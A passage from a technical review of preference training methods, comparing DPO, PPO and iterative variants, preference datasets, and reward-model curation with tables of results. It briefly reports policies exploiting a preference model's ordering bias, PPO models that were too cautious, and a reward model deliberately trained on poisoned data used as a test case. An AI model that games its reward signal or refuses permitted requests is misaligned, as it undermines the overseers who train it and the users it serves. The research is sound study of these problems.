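where p̂ is the reward model's estimate that people would make that choice, and α sets how much weight the original label keeps. The loss is −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p), where p is the probability implied by the policy's implicit rewards. With α = 0.5 and p̂ = 0.7, t is 0.85, and the loss is lowest at a reward gap of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. Like IPO, DP3O therefore has a finite target, but the target differs from pair to pair.

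The next table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over comparisons with the starting policy's answers and with the dataset's preferred answers.

| | Fixed answers | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| Separate reward model | 68.0 | 72.7 |

A separate reward model added 4.7 points with fixed answers and 5.9 with fresh ones. Fresh answers added 3.5 points without a separate reward model and 4.7 with one. The two factors helped by similar amounts, and each helped without the other. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, but in this experiment it closed only about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO.

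The bottom row also changes the type of label, since DP3O uses probabilities and iterative DPO uses plain choices. When Zhang and colleagues used probabilities in iterative training too, the win rate rose to 74.3%, so fresh answers added 6.3 points with the label type held constant. Softening every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO, which suggests that the benefit came from the reward model's estimates for individual pairs. These results come from one small model and one dataset, and the reported scores have no error bars across training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

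Distillation brought only a modest benefit with larger models. After training on UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 17.6% with DP3O and 15.1% with DPO, while Llama 3 8B had 19.3% with DP3O and 18.2% with DPO. Zhang and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier work, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

They also tested why an explicit reward model might learn more reliably. They assigned random labels to HH-RLHF pairs, then trained DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model on them for three passes, starting from the same 1.4-billion-parameter model. DPO memorised the random labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model's loss stayed at the level of guessing. This fits the idea that the implicit reward more easily picks up accidental features of the data. However, the explicit model might also have memorised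 the labels with longer training or a higher learning rate.

### What repeated rounds can add

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the choice of answers affects each DPO update. If each answer's score could change independently, a training step would make an answer more likely only when it won more of its comparisons than the policy's implicit reward predicted. An answer that wins 70% of the time would become less likely if the policy predicted 80%. An answer that appears in no comparison would get no direct correction, however bad it was. Sampling from the current policy helps because it adds the policy's own likely answers to the data.

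They then study a simple case in which the correct answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the prompt, and the policy has to learn the weights. Each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference. If training in each round is perfect, the share of the original error left after t rounds is

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}$$

where σ₀² is the variance of the first policy's answers. With β and σ₀² both equal to 1, a third of the error remains after one round, a fifth after two and a twenty-first after ten. Part of the benefit comes from moving the reference policy. If it stayed fixed, the penalty would leave a third of the error however long training lasted. In this model, picking the best of several samples strengthens the training signal most clearly when the policy is still far from the right answer.

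In a test on a real language model, Kim and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. They then replaced the preferred answers with the model's own best samples, and repeated this once with samples from the improved policy. The model from the first replacement beat the ordinary DPO model in 52.7% of comparisons, the second beat the first in 52.1%, and the second beat ordinary DPO in 58.6%. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two win rates imply only about 54.8% for the third, so the figures may be noisy by several points. A Skywork reward model trained on other data picked the samples, so the policy also gained information from outside UltraFeedback. The experiment supports the procedure as a whole but can't show how much of the gain came from fresh answers.

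### The judge's mistakes return

Kim and colleagues assume a judge with access to the true reward. In practice, online and iterative DPO rely on a reward model or an annotator, so they are exposed to the errors that dropping the reward model was meant to avoid. Tang and colleagues found during training that their preference model slightly favoured some answers because of the order in which they were presented. The online policies easily exploited this bias, so the researchers had to have each pair judged in both orders. The preference model also became less accurate as the policies moved away from its training data, which may partly explain why the online policies eventually got worse.

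Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a worse judge by flipping some of the labels in the original data. The table uses the same measure as before, the average win rate in per cent.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 68.0 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 59.6 | 40.9 | 44.2 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |

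With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still did better than offline DPO but worse than DP3O. With 45% flipped, each round of iterative DPO made the policy worse. The final policy beat the starting policy in only 16.8% of comparisons, while offline DPO's policy beat it in 52.1%.

The likely reason is how iterative DPO picks its pairs. It takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of eight answers, which tends to select answers that the reward model has badly misscored, and the next round starts from a policy already trained on those errors. Offline DPO also learned from bad labels, but it did not select pairs for extreme scores. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, too, the gain from iterative DPO depended on the model that scored the answers. New human labels on the current policy's answers could correct the reward model where it has become unreliable, but developers would have to keep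 paying for them as the policy changes.

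## Fourteen preference datasets and two training methods

Online and offline training both use a preference dataset, so the model can learn the dataset's faults either way. Ivison and colleagues measured how much the choice of dataset matters compared with the choice of training method. They took Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that already followed instructions, and trained it with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets, then with both DPO and PPO on five of them.

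They scored every model on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning (including maths), coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall score is the average of the six categories.

### DPO on each dataset

The table shows the starting model and nine of the 14 datasets. StackExchange, like SHP-2, infers preferences from votes on a public website.

| Trained on | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
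|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
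| Nectar | 180,099 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 60,908 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-grained scores | 60,908 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The best dataset raised the overall score by 4.2 points and the worst lowered it by 5.3. Most of the improvement was in truthfulness and instruction following. Factual knowledge scores stayed within a point of one another, so the datasets changed the model's behavior more than its factual knowledge.

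More pairs did not reliably help. Training on HH-RLHF, which has 17 times as many pairs as HelpSteer, gave almost the same score, and training on half a million pairs from SHP-2 gave practically no overall gain.

Ivison and colleagues put more weight on how the labels were made. UltraFeedback counts as two of the 14 datasets because they chose its preferred answers in two ways, by a single overall score and by the average of separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The version with averaged scores did 0.7 points better. HelpSteer's labels also come from averaging separate scores, which may be why it did well for its size.

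The quality of the answers seemed to matter less. Ivison and colleagues made three subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 10,000 prompts, using answers from only the strongest, middling or weakest of the models that generated the dataset's answers. The resulting policies scored 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which tested training on six modified versions of UltraFeedback, found instead that the quality of the preferred answer mattered most, and far more than the gap in quality between the two answers. These results are hard to reconcile, because the strongest models' subset had better preferred answers but gave no advantage.

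UltraFeedback may lead partly because GPT-4 scored its answers and also judges two of the three instruction-following benchmarks. But training on UltraFeedback also produced the highest truthfulness score, which comes from a different judge.

### The same pairs with DPO and PPO

For the second experiment, Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, and left Chatbot Arena 2023 at 20,465. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. The last four columns show PPO's score minus DPO's.

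| Dataset | DPO overall | PPO overall | Overall difference | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-grained | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
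| Average | 57.7 | 58.4 | +0.7 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO scored higher overall on all five datasets. Ivison and colleagues report that its lead is statistically significant, but five datasets are a small sample, and the scores have no error bars from repeated runs.

Results within categories vary a lot between datasets. PPO's average advantage in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena. Coding is the only category in which PPO led on every dataset, and much of that lead comes from DPO lowering scores where PPO did not. On Nectar, for example, DPO lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 39.0, while PPO raised it slightly to 45.6.

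Truthfulness is the category where PPO did worse than DPO. PPO was less truthful with every dataset except UltraFeedback, one of five, and with StackExchange and Chatbot Arena it scored below the starting model.

PPO also made the model much more likely to write out its reasoning on maths problems, which may explain some of its gains there. But with UltraFeedback, PPO took three days, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours.

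### How much larger the dataset effect is

Overall scores varied by 9.5 points across the 14 datasets, while PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points. The dataset seems to matter more than the training method, but comparing these two numbers exaggerates how much more.

The gap between datasets is the distance between the best and worst of 14, while the gap between training methods is an average difference between two. Adding more datasets can widen the first gap but not narrow it. The 14 datasets also differ greatly in size, from about 7,000 pairs to 500,000. For the comparison with PPO, Ivison and colleagues chose mostly datasets that had done well, so the result may not hold for the weaker ones. PPO's lead also combines the effects of a separate reward model and on-policy data.

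*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites the same paper for an 8% improvement from better data and a 2.5% improvement from using PPO instead of DPO. These figures aren't comparable either, because the 8% is roughly the largest gain over the starting model in truthfulness and instruction following, while the 2.5% is PPO's largest lead over DPO in maths.

A fairer comparison uses only the five datasets in the second experiment. Pairs of these datasets differ by an average of 2.9 points with DPO and 2.8 with PPO, about four times the average difference between the methods. The five datasets also rank in the same order under both methods. DPO with UltraFeedback scored 61.0, at least 2.3 points more than PPO with any of the other four.

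Dataset size explains little of this. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on the full and reduced versions of three datasets. Reducing them lowered the overall score by 0.3 points for HH-RLHF, 0.8 for Nectar and 1.1 for StackExchange. Individual categories could change much more. StackExchange's truthfulness score fell from 67.4 to 56.2, no higher than the starting model's.

### What Chatbot Arena did to safety

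The starting model scored 91.8 on safety. Training on the Chatbot Arena 2023 labels lowered that score to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO, so the drop with PPO was about half as large.

The safety score combines two tests. One measures how often the model writes toxic text in response to prompts designed to elicit it. The other checks whether the model refuses unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones that look similar. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. But they may instead have voted against refusals, and the combined score can't separate the two explanations.

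Apart from safety, Chatbot Arena 2023 was a good dataset. Training on it with DPO raised the average of the other five categories from 49.8 to 52.2, the fourth-best result among the 14 datasets, so a developer who tested only those categories would have considered the training a success.

PPO did less damage than DPO and kept most of the benefit, raising instruction following by 5.5 points compared with DPO's 6.6. This may be because the PPO policy stayed closer to the starting model. Ivison and colleagues trained it for one pass with a KL coefficient of 0.05, and the DPO policy for three passes with β at 0.01. We would need a comparison at equal KL divergence to tell whether PPO handled the faulty labels better or just changed the model less. The two methods' safety scores differed by less than a point on the other four datasets, so this result doesn't show that PPO is generally safer.

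### Five datasets on newer models

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five open datasets by using DPO to train eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They kept each model's training settings the same across datasets. The datasets were UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 (a successor to HelpSteer), two general mixtures called TuluDPO and ORPO, and Code-Preference-Pairs, which contrasts working code with code containing deliberate bugs.

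They then looked for faults in the individual pairs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled each prompt's subject, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model called FsfairX scored both answers. In every dataset except the one for code, FsfairX gave the higher score to the answer labelled as worse in 20% to 30% of pairs.

Many of the pairs that Djuhera and colleagues describe as misaligned may be labeled correctly, because FsfairX makes mistakes too and people often disagree about which answer is better. FsfairX is also not fully independent of UltraFeedback, which was part of its training data.

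However, removing the disputed pairs helped. The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks for two of the models, before and after filtering.

| Trained on | Pairs, roughly | Llama 3.1 8B | Filtered | Qwen 2.5 7B | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50.1 | – | 56.6 | – |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO | 44,000 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
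| HelpSteer2 | 11,000 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

Filtering raised the average score in all ten comparisons, by a mean of 0.9 points, even though it left fewer pairs to train on. Filtering also adds information from FsfairX, so part of the gain may come from that information and not just from removing bad labels. Djuhera and colleagues also tried keeping only the pairs with the largest reward gaps in a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, and this made both models worse.

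TuluDPO was the best of the original datasets for all eight models. It is also by far the largest, and it includes much of UltraFeedback, so the ranking does not separate quality from quantity.

Code-Preference-Pairs shows the risk of relying on one narrow dataset. Training on it raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. The Qwen model made a similar gain in coding with no loss on ARC-Challenge, so the harm a dataset does also depends on the model.

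### What careful selection gained

Djuhera and colleagues used their labels to build a new mixture, UltraMix, with about 190,000 pairs. They started with clear prompts that were not very easy, kept pairs whose preference labels matched FsfairX's ranking, and dropped those whose preferred answer scored poorly. The first version was weak in coding and instruction following, so they added pairs on maths, code, information seeking and reasoning.

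UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and it beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. It scored 56.0 on the Llama model and 62.1 on the Qwen model. Just removing the disputed pairs from TuluDPO would have achieved almost half of UltraMix's gain on Llama and over a third on Qwen. About 81% of UltraMix comes from TuluDPO, so it is closer to a cleaned and rebalanced TuluDPO than to an even mixture of five datasets.

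The balance of subjects seems to matter as well as the labels. When Djuhera and colleagues filtered the mixture only by agreement, the Llama model scored 51.7 overall, about two points below ordinary TuluDPO. It scored 13.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 22.7 for TuluDPO. Filtering only by prompt quality gave an overall score of 53.3, also below TuluDPO.

The size of UltraMix's advantage is less certain than it appears from these figures, because Djuhera and colleagues adjusted the recipe after seeing benchmark results, then reported scores on the same benchmarks. The results on the six additional models make it less likely that the gain is specific to Llama or Qwen, but they don't show whether it extends to other tasks.

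The final adjustment is also puzzling. Djuhera and colleagues describe it as adding 3,000 pairs, and it raised the Llama model's average by 0.7 points. But in their own breakdown, UltraFeedback's share of the mixture fell from 9.2% to 4.4%, a loss of nearly 9,000 pairs, so the adjustment must have involved more than those additions.

None of the 14 benchmarks measures safety. A dataset with the same fault as Chatbot Arena could have done well in this comparison.

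### DPO and PPO on newer models

Ivison and colleagues repeated part of their comparison on Llama 3 8B, using UltraFeedback. The starting model scored 61.3, DPO reached 64.1 and PPO reached 64.9. These scores favor PPO, although a sentence in the paper describes DPO as the better method here. PPO again scored lower than DPO on truthfulness (69.6 against 71.4) and higher on instruction following (56.0 against 50.4).

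A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the full experiment on newer models, with both methods applied to the same labels from several datasets. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites Ivison and colleagues as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data is good, but their results do not support this. PPO's lead over DPO was tied for its largest on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets. DPO beat PPO in Dai and colleagues' experiment, but that PPO run had no KL penalty.

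A narrower result favours DPO on consistency. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from helpfulness and harmlessness, then compared the changes in the model's weights across three random seeds. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction, was at least 0.998 for DPO and between 0.87 and 0.93 for PPO. The PPO versions balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better but tended to be too cautious. If PPO varies this much in ordinary training too, a lead of 0.7 points could change considerably with different seeds.

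Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent the right answer. They also construct a case where the true reward depends on only a few features and RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to learn it.

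## Training on many preference datasets at once

UltraMix combined five datasets to train policies with DPO. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined more than 40 public sources to train explicit reward models. They collected 40 million preference pairs, kept 26 million, and trained eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The best scored far above earlier open reward models on standard tests. But pooling existing datasets unchanged brought almost no improvement, and most of the gain came from removing and correcting labels.

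### Shared ancestry among open reward models

Developers of open reward models had mostly measured progress on RewardBench. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading models on RewardBench and on several newer tests. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on the other tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same.

Two of these models, FsfairX and ArmoRM, were trained on the same collection of preference data. ArmoRM extends FsfairX with separate scores for several qualities of an answer. It scored 90.4% on RewardBench, 5.7 points above FsfairX, but averaged 63.5% on six other benchmarks, about a point below FsfairX. Changes to the training loss did not help much either. Among the reward models built on Gemma 2 27B, an earlier Skywork model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss had the best average.

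Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 were either derived from the same model or trained on very similar data. This matters for ensembles because related reward models are likely to share errors. When Liu and colleagues used two earlier Skywork models to decide which preference labels to keep, people agreed with 69% of the labels kept by one model and 72% of those kept by the other. Using both models together gave 71% agreement, no better than the stronger model alone.

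### How the pairs were chosen

More than 99% of the collected samples contained text written by language models. Information-seeking questions and coding tasks made up 73% of the data. Liu and colleagues began with a pool of fewer than a million pairs, including all those that already had human labels. Language models described each pair by its task type, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer would need, and how an annotator should judge it.

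Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, then checked a subset by hand to produce the gold labels. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. Each pair took ten seconds to five minutes and cost 10 to 70 cents. The team labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. If annotators could not tell which answer was better, they discarded the pair.

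The next step was to find where the current reward model was weak. The researchers tested it on the gold pairs, then searched the pool for similar pairs that still needed reliable labels. Let p be the probability that the reward model gave to the human annotator's choice. The number of similar pairs to retrieve was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

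Each gold pair that the model ranked wrongly therefore added eight new pairs. A gold pair that it ranked correctly with 60% probability added four, and one that it ranked correctly with 90% probability added one.

Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs. Their prompt included similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The researchers combined each model's repeated judgements, then combined the results across models. The new labels went into the training data for the next reward model. After eight rounds, the first stage had produced about a million pairs.

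The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. It used the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked pairs. A pair stayed in the dataset if the model trained on human-checked pairs agreed with its existing label and either the other reward model or the language-model judges also agreed. This left the 26 million pairs. An experimental version also used discarded pairs with their labels swapped.

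People who reviewed a sample of these decisions agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had swapped. So even the curated data contains many labels that a human reviewer would dispute.

### Results on seven benchmarks

The next table gives the accuracy (in per cent) of the best model trained only on the 26 million pairs, an earlier Skywork model of the same size, and INF-ORM, the strongest earlier open model in the comparison.

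| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier Skywork, 8B | INF-ORM, 70B | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 93.1 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | Choosing the best of several answers on new prompts | 71.8 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference | Agreement with Chatbot Arena votes | 62.2 | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | Answers that can be checked | 62.5 | 64.4 | 83.4 |
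| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 66.6 | 70.5 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | Subtle errors and differences in style | 64.7 | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | Hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code | 62.9 | 70.2 | 80.0 |
| Average | | 69.1 | 73.8 | 85.8 |

Both 8-billion-parameter models started from Llama 3.1, so a better base model cannot explain the 16.7-point gain in average score. The score rose 3.3 points on RewardBench, where little room for improvement remained, and 28.1 points on RM-Bench. The hardest part of RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with a wrong one in a more attractive style. Accuracy there rose from 49.3% to 86.5%, which suggests the new model relied much less on style.

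The base model still mattered. A Qwen3 model of the same size, trained on the same 26 million pairs, averaged 79.3%, 6.5 points below the Llama model.

These are the developers' own results. To keep test questions out of the training data, they removed any pair that shared a sequence of 13 tokens with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter search later found no further contamination. But a model trained on more than 40 sources has probably seen data resembling most benchmarks, so its scores reflect wide coverage as well as an ability to transfer. In a separate comparison of datasets, a reward model trained only on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes scored 69.4% on PPE Preference, which also consists of Chatbot Arena votes, but averaged 61.7% across the seven benchmarks.

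The scores may also be weak evidence about questions where people disagree. Annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and dropped those they could not decide on. Liu and colleagues observe that the benchmarks, too, mostly contain pairs with a clear preference.

### More pairs or better labels

Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of the popular open datasets and mixtures, and another on all of them combined, to see how well existing data works without curation. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

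| Trained on | Average of seven benchmarks | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing mixture (OLMo 2 1B) | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| Everything combined | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness and red-teaming | 44.8 | 41.9 |

Training on all the datasets together gave nearly the same average as training on UltraFeedback alone, and the combined model did not come first on any of the seven benchmarks. Pooling still protected against a very poor choice of dataset, since many single datasets scored well below 68.9%.

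A second experiment followed an early version of the curated dataset through the eight rounds of the first stage. The rows of the next table all start from the same collected pairs but differ in how the labels were treated.

| Treatment of the collected pairs | Average score at the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, nothing removed | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
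| The same, with rejected pairs swapped and added back | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with rejected pairs swapped and added back | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Filtering with human guidance gave a final score 6.8 points higher than keeping every pair, even though it left fewer pairs to train on. Swapping the labels on the pairs it rejected added another four points, which means many of them were useful comparisons with the wrong label. Without human guidance, swapping made almost no difference, probably because the automatic filter was worse at identifying wrong labels.

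The later, larger stage showed the same contrast. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced a model no better than the one trained on the small starting dataset, while adding curated pairs kept improving the score. About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of this early version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outscore the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. More data helped once the labels were good, but the effects of quantity and label quality are hard to separate completely because curation also changes which subjects and kinds of pair remain.

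"Human guidance" here includes giving annotators tools and instructions, as well as asking which answer they like. Liu and colleagues started from a reward model that averaged 71.0 and had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. The labels raised the score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had language models' descriptions of each pair, and by 3.2 points when they had search engines, language models and the full instructions. The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the 0.4-point gain could be noise. In a related test, labels from language models alone added 0.1 points.

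### When two datasets disagree

Curation can correct mistaken labels, but it is less clear what to do when two groups of labellers consistently apply different standards.

Suppose two preference datasets both include users asking how to pick the lock on their own shed, and labellers choose between a polite refusal and instructions. In the dataset collected to make a model harmless, labellers prefer the refusal in 90% of pairs, while in the one collected to make a model helpful, they prefer the instructions in 90%. If a developer combines equal numbers of these pairs from each dataset, the instructions win half the comparisons. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gap is then zero, so the reward model learns to score the two responses equally, even though both groups of labellers had a strong preference.

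If the helpfulness dataset is three times as large, the labels favour instructions in 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% of the comparisons. The best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of instructions. A model with this gap matches 90% of the helpfulness labels and 10% of the harmlessness labels. The gap depends on how many pairs each project happened to publish.

The model could fit both datasets if it could tell them apart, for example by how their prompts are formatted. It would then reward refusals in one format and instructions in the other, which is useless for a new prompt. Liu and colleagues saw something like this in early experiments, where reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn accidental cues such as text format. They describe these findings as under-studied and give no figures.

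Real preference datasets can conflict so strongly that a reward model trained on one scores below chance on another. The reward model trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness and red-teaming pairs agreed with only 41.9% of the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE Preference, whereas irrelevant training should have produced about 50% agreement. The HH-RLHF labels may have taught it to favour cautious answers that Chatbot Arena voters dislike, although differences in length or style could also explain the low score.

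The filter behind Skywork-Reward-V2 settles such conflicts by following the labels of one group of annotators under one set of instructions. This makes the training data more consistent but doesn't show that the discarded preferences were wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may leave out minority preferences and that a single reward model may not capture the full range of what people want.

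### Mixed and single-dataset reward models compared

A reward model needs enough capacity to learn several sets of preferences at once. Zeng, Dai and colleagues trained reward models on five sources in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023): summaries, WebGPT, OASST1 (volunteers' conversations with an assistant), and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. For each test set, they compared a model trained on the mixture with the best model trained on a single dataset.

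With Pythia 1.4B, the mixed model was less accurate than the specialist for each of the five datasets. With Llama 2 7B, it beat the specialists on summaries, WebGPT and OASST1, and trailed them by less than before on helpfulness and harmlessness. The larger model apparently had enough capacity to learn preferences that the smaller one could not learn together. Increasing the model to 13 billion parameters brought little further gain in accuracy.

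This result is consistent with the combined dataset's poor performance in the Skywork experiments. Zeng and colleagues tested on the same five sources they trained on, while the Skywork benchmarks mostly measure whether the extra sources help on other data.

Zeng and colleagues also averaged the specialists' scores. The average was inaccurate, which they took as evidence of conflicting preferences. But the scores differed greatly in scale, so the specialist with the largest scores could have dominated the average even without a conflict.

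Accuracy did not capture all the effects of mixing. A reward model's predicted probabilities can be wrong even when its ranking is right. Doubling every score, for example, turns a predicted 73% into 88% without changing the order. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups pairs by the model's confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share ranked correctly in each group, and averages those gaps weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident on 60 pairs and ranks 75% of them correctly, and is 60% confident on another 40 and ranks 60% of them correctly, its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

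Mixed training usually produced worse calibration than single-dataset training, even where accuracy was similar. Using a larger model did not reliably fix this. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the mixed model's calibration error was 0.018 with 1.4 billion parameters and 0.028 with 7 billion.

### Reweighting the datasets during training

Ordinary mixing gives each dataset a weight proportional to its size. Zeng and colleagues proposed MORE, which recalculates the weights for every batch. It computes the change each dataset's examples would make to the reward model's output layer, then chooses the weights that minimize the combined change. Conflicting changes tend to cancel, leaving the changes that the datasets have in common.

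For example, suppose an output layer has one weight for accuracy and another for refusals. Dataset A would change these weights by (2, 1) and dataset B by (2, −3). Equal weighting gives (2, −1), so the model learns to reward accuracy and penalise refusals. With a weight of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, the combined change is (2, 0). The model still learns the shared preference for accuracy, and this batch leaves the refusal weight unchanged.

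With Llama 2 7B, MORE cut the calibration error on helpfulness and harmlessness from 0.028 to 0.014 and left accuracy almost unchanged (72.3%, against 72.4% with ordinary mixing). Its calibration on those two datasets improved as the researchers increased the number of sources from two to five. On the other three sources, it was slightly worse calibrated than the specialists. One would expect this from a method that favours shared preferences over those specific to one dataset.

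### Mixing datasets for DPO

In DPO, too, larger datasets have more influence than smaller ones. *HAF-RM* (2024) found that DPO lost accuracy on some of the sources in a mixture. This problem may not be specific to DPO, since Zeng and colleagues' small explicit reward models also did worse on every source when trained on all five.

*AutoMixAlign* (2025) adjusts the mixture of datasets during DPO training. It first trains a separate specialist model on each dataset and records its loss. It then trains one policy on all the datasets, prioritizing those where the policy's loss most exceeds the specialist's, either by giving them more weight in the loss or by sampling more pairs from them.

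The method compares the shared policy's loss on each dataset with a specialist's because some datasets are harder to fit than others. Suppose the specialists reach a loss of 0.40 on safety and 0.60 on chat, while the shared policy reaches 0.50 and 0.62. Chat has the higher loss, but the policy is only 0.02 behind the specialist there. It is 0.10 behind on safety, so the method shifts training towards safety. If noisy labels make a dataset hard for every model to fit, the specialist's loss will also be high, and the method will not shift training towards that dataset.

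In experiments with four datasets, this approach did better overall than ordinary DPO on the pooled data. But it requires an extra training run for each dataset and relies on DPO's loss, which Rafailov and colleagues found to be a poor predictor of answer quality. Also, no choice of weights can make one policy fit two datasets whose preferred answers to the same prompt are opposite.

### Preferences that small changes can reverse

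A reward model can be accurate on many benchmarks and still make unstable judgements. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested whether small edits meant to preserve the meaning of two answers could reverse a model's preference between them. It used harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF and pairs based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests truthfulness. The four reward models were two from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, a safety-trained model called Beaver, and a model that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on partly poisoned data.

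The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly at first, and the percentage of those correct rankings that the changes reversed.

| Reward model | Test data | Correct at first | Reversed by rewording | Reversed by added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | HH-RLHF | 61.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| | TruthfulQA | 28.4 | 63.1 | 85.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | HH-RLHF | 63.8 | 37.8 | 33.1 |
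| | TruthfulQA | 28.4 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
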